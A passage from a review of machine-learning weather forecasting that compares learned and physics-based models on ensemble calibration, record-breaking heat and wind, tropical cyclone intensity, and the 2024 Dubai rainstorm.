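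The risk may be small for ordinary midlatitude storms. A learned ensemble's spread depends on the weather at the start of the forecast. Wind shear and stability, which set how fast storms grow, vary far more between winter and summer, and from week to week, than they are likely to change with a few degrees of warming. A network that has learned how errors grow in a strong jet stream could therefore apply this in a warmer climate too. Errors that begin in thunderstorms are a greater concern, because warmer air can hold more moisture than the network's training data contained, and learned models already fail to reproduce the fastest error growth.

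Several ensembles do well in tests on recent years, but these are mild tests because the years are so close to the training period that any change in error growth would be tiny. Wessel and colleagues found that GenCast and WeatherNext 2 had about the right spread for land temperatures in 2022, although GenCast's was slightly too small when its forecast uncertainty was high. For 2020, *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios of ensemble spread to forecast error near 1, and *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports ratios within 4% of 1 from day 3. WIND's ensemble was overconfident early in its 2021 forecasts, but its ratio approached 1 over two weeks.

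Simulated warmer climates offer hints, but from models that do a different job:

- Duan and colleagues found that the spread of NeuralGCM's heatwave ensemble was similar in 2021 and 2050. They count this as a sign of stability, but it would be a fault if real uncertainty grew. They had also discarded every member whose winds strayed too far from the observed pattern, which limits the spread in both periods.
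- *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) reports ratios of about 1.01 to 1.08 for a future emissions scenario left out of training, so the spread was slightly too large. The network imitates long climate simulations and does not forecast the weather from a known start.
- *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) reports that calibration errors were about five times as large in a simulated end-of-century climate as in a pre-industrial one. The models there estimate how climate change affects extreme events, so the result shows only that probabilities learned from the past can become unreliable.

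No published test appears to measure the spread-skill ratio of a learned weather ensemble in a simulated warmer climate. Rackow and colleagues ran only single forecasts and warned that a well-calibrated ensemble for such a climate would need careful training.

Their setup could provide the missing test. Researchers could take starting states from the 2020s and the 2040s of the same climate simulation, add errors like those in a real analysis, and run a learned ensemble and a physics-based one from each state. Using one simulation would avoid differences between reference data sets, and subtracting each model's average bias would separate drift from error growth. The physics-based ensemble would show whether errors grow faster in the warmer years, and the learned ensemble's spread-to-error ratio would show whether its spread kept up. The test would need several years from each period, because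 ordinary year-to-year differences could easily hide a change of a few per cent.

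## Record-breaking weather: two verification studies that disagree

Learned models that drift towards their training climate may still be wrong by only a fraction of a degree on an ordinary day. But heatwaves and storms do the most damage when they break records, and studies disagree about how well learned models forecast those events. One 2026 study found that ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based run forecasts records better than three leading networks. Another found that newer learned ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble. Both results can be right, because the studies compared different kinds of forecast. Experiments on hurricanes and desert rain test more directly whether a network can forecast weather stronger than any it was trained on in the same region. They suggest that it can do so only if its training data include similar storms from other regions.

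### Why records are the hardest test

In 39 years of training data, a July day among the hottest 5% for its location has dozens of counterparts, but a record has none, so the network has to forecast a value that never occurred there at that time of year. The equations in a physics-based model don't limit it to values that have occurred before. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe an early example of the problem in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network that reproduced Lorenz's 1963 system almost perfectly, but when they left part of the system's range out of the training data, the network forecast that part very poorly.

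Warming makes record-breaking heat more common. In an unchanging climate, the most recent of 40 years would have a one-in-40 chance of holding the heat record for a given place and month, and the same chance of holding the cold record. But in 2020, heat records over land outnumbered cold records by about five to one.

### Single forecasts against ECMWF's high-resolution run

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report that count in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They are a different group from the one that ran the 2019 twin experiments. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, using four times of day. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. The test year 2020 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345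 wind records over land outside Antarctica. A single heatwave can account for thousands of these, because each cell and time counts separately.

The group tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, a learned model from Fudan University in Shanghai, against HRES. Over all days, every network beat HRES on surface wind at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The result was the same in 2018, across seasons and in most climate zones.

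The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Most of this growth came from bias, with forecasts too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecast near the most extreme value in the training data. A network that could not forecast above an old record of 40 °C would be at least 1 °C too low on a 41 °C day and at least 4 °C too low on a 44 °C day. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

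The networks also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted about the right number. A model that predicts too few records can still identify the right days, so the group raised or lowered all the forecasts by varying amounts before checking which ones passed the record. HRES still gave fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records.

### Learned ensembles in the heat of 2022

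Wessel and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair, because networks trained on squared error forecast an average, which rarely reaches an extreme, while HRES produces one possible outcome. They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using the 2022 land temperature forecasts used for the overall scores given earlier. They tested GenCast (called WeatherGen in the paper) and WeatherNext 2, up to five days ahead, against the raw ECMWF ensemble and a version of it corrected using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

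Their main measure of whether a forecast identified records was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a record a 30% chance scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not. The score covers every day, so a forecast that constantly predicts records scores worse on the many days without one.

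| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Share of observed records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for every 100 the forecasts implied, 72 hours ahead | 148 | 72 | 94–96 | 97 |
| RMSE of the ensemble mean on records | 2.8–4.1 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C | 1.4–2.9 °C |

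The ranges in the second and fourth rows cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few records as the learned ensembles, but partly because it forecast too many. The learned ensembles gave more accurate probabilities, though their advantage over the uncorrected ensemble shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. They also did better on the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the forecast above a threshold, here the old record.

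For example, four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts for London on 19 July 2022. At 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the ECMWF ensemble forecast a temperature below the observed one, while the learned ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near it. For Brussels, the learned ensembles were too hot at first, but their later forecasts corrected this. The ECMWF ensemble was too cool throughout.

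### Does averaging explain the networks' errors?

Suppose forecasters know that tomorrow's high will be either 36 or 42 °C, with equal chances, and that the old record is 40 °C. A forecast of the average, 39 °C, never predicts a record, while a single run gives 42 °C half the time and so sometimes predicts one. This supports Wessel's explanation of why networks trained on squared error forecast too few records.

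It does not explain why their errors were larger on record days. On days that reach 42 °C, the average forecast is 3 °C too low. The single run is right half the time and 6 °C too low the other half, so it is also 3 °C too low on average, but its RMSE is 4.2 °C. The average forecast therefore has the smaller RMSE even on record days, if both forecasts use equally good information.

Wessel and colleagues also argue that scoring only record-breaking days favours HRES. Choosing cases by their outcome rewards forecasts that tend to be too hot. In the example, a forecaster who always predicted 42 °C would look perfect on record days. But a single run is no hotter on average than an ideal ensemble around it, so this selection alone would not put HRES ahead. HRES must also have had better information about those days, tended to predict higher temperatures than the networks, or benefited from the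 data used to score it.

One of the group's own results also supports this. When records fell in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ECMWF ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases, compared with the half or so expected by chance. The ensemble ran on a coarser grid than HRES that year, and observed temperatures were above all its members far more often than below them. The ECMWF ensemble was therefore a weaker baseline than HRES on hot days, and beating it does not show that a learned ensemble would also beat a physics-based ensemble as good as HRES.

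Averaging also makes forecasts fall further short as the weather gets more extreme. If forecasts and observations have a correlation of 0.95 and temperatures follow a bell curve, an ideal average underestimates departures from normal by 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. That is 1 °C on a day 10 °C above normal and 1.4 °C on a day 14 °C above. An ideal single run falls short by the same amount on average. The steady growth of the networks' errors is therefore weak evidence of a cap by itself. The much smaller growth of HRES's errors is better evidence.

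To check for the selection problem, Zhang's group scored the cases in which both HRES and GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two studies that applied the best possible statistical correction to single forecasts from learned and physics-based models before scoring them. In those studies, the learned forecasts contained more information about extremes. Averaging probably explains many of the records that the networks missed, but it has not accounted for their larger errors.

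### Which analysis counts as the truth

Records depend heavily on the data used to identify them. By Wessel's definition, ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022 and the analyses from which HRES starts contain 795,818, but only 317,268 cases are in both. The two data sets differ most over mountains and coasts, where the finer grid of the HRES analyses shows hot and cold spots that ERA5 smooths out.

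Wessel's main results use the HRES analyses, on which the developers had fine-tuned both learned ensembles. When the group switched to ERA5, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage. They still beat the ECMWF ensemble on records 84 hours ahead, when it is daytime over most land, but did worse at 72 hours. The group also tested an older GenCast, trained only on ERA5, on 2020. It clearly beat the ECMWF ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last against the HRES analyses.

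The group also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which both analyses use. In this test, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. This confirms that the learned ensembles are ahead, but 10% is much less than the 24% from the main test. Half of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, while 62 to 63% were above every member of the ECMWF ensemble.

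Zhang's comparison has a similar weakness. Like the original GraphCast study, it scored each side against its own reference data, so the two sides were tested on different records. The group repeated the test with all forecasts scored against the HRES analyses, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather suited to operational data, and HRES again did better. But the switch to HRES analyses raised the number of wind records in 2020 from 53,345 to 338,235, mostly, it seems, because the finer grid has stronger winds than the ERA5 values that defined the records. HRES runs on that finer grid, so it had an advantage. GraphCast also had an advantage, because its fine-tuning data covered 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

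### How far the two results conflict

| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, as single forecasts | GenCast and WeatherNext 2, as ensembles |
| Physics-based opponent | HRES, a single run | ECMWF ensemble |
| Years | 2018 and 2020 | 2022 |
| Records | Heat, cold and wind | Heat |
| What a record has to beat | All earlier values for that place and month | All earlier values for that place, month and hour of day |
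| Main measure | Error on record days | Accuracy of probabilities on all days |
| Better on records | HRES | Learned ensembles |

The two studies define a record differently. In Zhang's study, a new value had to beat about 4,700 earlier ones. In Wessel's, it had to beat only the values for the same hour, about 1,200. A midnight temperature of 28 °C can therefore count as a record in Wessel's study, even in a place where afternoons often reach 35 °C. Forecasting unusually warm nights is useful because hot nights are dangerous, but a network that predicts 28 °C there is not going beyond the range of its training data. Wessel's study is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation (forecasting beyond that range).

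Wessel's study also covers one year, one variable and lead times up to five days. The variable is temperature, which is easier to forecast than rain or peak wind because it varies smoothly from place to place. Almeida and colleagues found that learned models capture extremes of temperature better than extremes of rain. Wessel's group says its results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that any such limits do not yet make learned forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's.

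The study also tested a different kind of learned model from those Zhang criticised, and this model did better than a physics-based forecast that was also different from Zhang's. The study did not group the records by margin, so we don't know whether learned ensembles fall further behind as records become more extreme. A direct test would run learned and physics-based ensembles on Zhang's stricter records, group these by margin and score the forecasts against station observations.

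Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies comparing learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes, not including Wessel's. Only a handful dealt explicitly with records, and almost all of those used networks trained to make a single forecast. The reviewers conclude that physics-based models are still better on records. The individual cases they describe are more mixed. In December 2022, a cold front brought temperature drops of more than 34 °C in 12 hours to the US High Plains. Three to four days ahead, learned models timed the front better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models did not forecast such a sharp drop in temperature. In the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, a learned ensemble called GenEPS gave better probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble, although the average forecasts of both were too cool in the north-east.

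Wessel's study is more relevant to heat warnings up to five days ahead, because forecasters base warnings on probabilities and can now use learned ensembles. Its results favour those ensembles over the raw ECMWF ensemble. Zhang's results are a good reason not to rely on a single learned forecast when a record is possible.

### Peak winds in tropical cyclones

Learned ensembles can still underestimate peak winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones of hurricane strength. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the ECMWF ensemble in about 90% of cases. It also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated the peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed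 within 10% of the reference analysis.

Averaging cannot be the reason here, because the group took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before combining the members. As with the AIFS, the training data are a likelier cause. Even after fine-tuning on ECMWF's operational analyses, the learned ensembles' wind speeds remained close to those in ERA5, which are too weak in cyclones. A network can therefore underestimate an extreme without failing to extrapolate, because the examples it learned from were too weak.

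### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

To test extrapolation directly, researchers can remove strong storms from the training data and see whether the network can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The group prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

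- The full data set.
- One without any weather map on which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.
- One of the same size, with other maps removed at random and all the strong cyclones kept.
- One without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only.
- One without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

They trained five networks on each of the five datasets and tested all 25 on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

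The networks trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. When the forecast began before a storm became strong, the storm intensified for about a day, then almost stopped intensifying near 988 hPa, the limit of the training data, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with the storm already stronger than that, the network weakened it.

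In all of these networks' forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, the storm weakened at first and its pressure then stayed above 980 hPa for five days. Anyone relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane rather than a Category 5, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

Standard scores did not reveal the problem. All the networks had similar RMSE and ACC, globally and in the tropics, and similar skill on weaker cyclones. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Midlatitude storms and tropical cyclones get their energy in different ways, so wind and pressure are related differently in them.

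Strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong cyclones from just one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, could still intensify storms there, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. They were less accurate than networks trained on the full data, although they did about as well on three of the 13 western Pacific storms. The Atlantic test was easier because Atlantic storms accounted for only about 9% of the maps removed in the global experiment, compared with 51% for the western Pacific.

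This is the clearest evidence that a network can fail to extrapolate, because the groups of networks differed only in their training data. Sun and colleagues used one early model that makes single forecasts, which they chose because it took little enough computing to train 25 times. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a learned ensemble.

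### The Dubai storm

The same group found a case where a network did forecast something far beyond the local record. On 16 April 2024, a storm brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, and up to 259.5 mm elsewhere in the United Arab Emirates, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, the average over a 100 km square around Dubai was 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm.

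Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right at five days, but its peak was below the old maximum of 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the storm fairly accurately, so the case does not show that learned models were better. Messori and colleagues report that, in a later version of the study, the AIFS did similarly well up to eight days ahead.

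Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast's success to "translocation", meaning that it learned from similar storms in other regions. The wind and the humidity around Dubai were each within their local range, but their combination, a very strong flow of moist air from the south, was new there. However, the training data contained many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north that brought at least as much rain.

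The evidence for translocation is indirect. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would have taken too much computation, so the group traced which parts of the starting state influenced its six-hour rain forecast for Dubai. They found influence from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. This shows which current weather affects the forecast, but not which past storms GraphCast learned from. A simpler reason to expect translocation is that GraphCast applies the same learned rules at every point of its internal mesh, so training on a storm over the United States can change how it forecasts one over Arabia.

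Translocation has limits even when the training data include stronger storms. The group picked five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each with more than 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast forecast their rain poorly five days ahead, although the storms were within the range of the global training data, near its upper end. The group attributes the poor forecasts to the rarity of such storms and the difficulty networks have in learning small-scale features.

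A local record can therefore be a fairly ordinary event for a model trained on the whole planet. London's 40 °C in July 2022 would not be unusual in southern Spain. If translocation worked as well for heat as it seems to have for the Dubai storm, networks should forecast most of today's heat records well. Yet the errors Zhang and colleagues measured grew with the margin over each location's own record, which suggests that the networks they tested relied heavily on local data. Translocation could not help with heat in the hottest parts of the world, such as the Persian Gulf coast, where a new record may have no counterpart anywhere in the training data.
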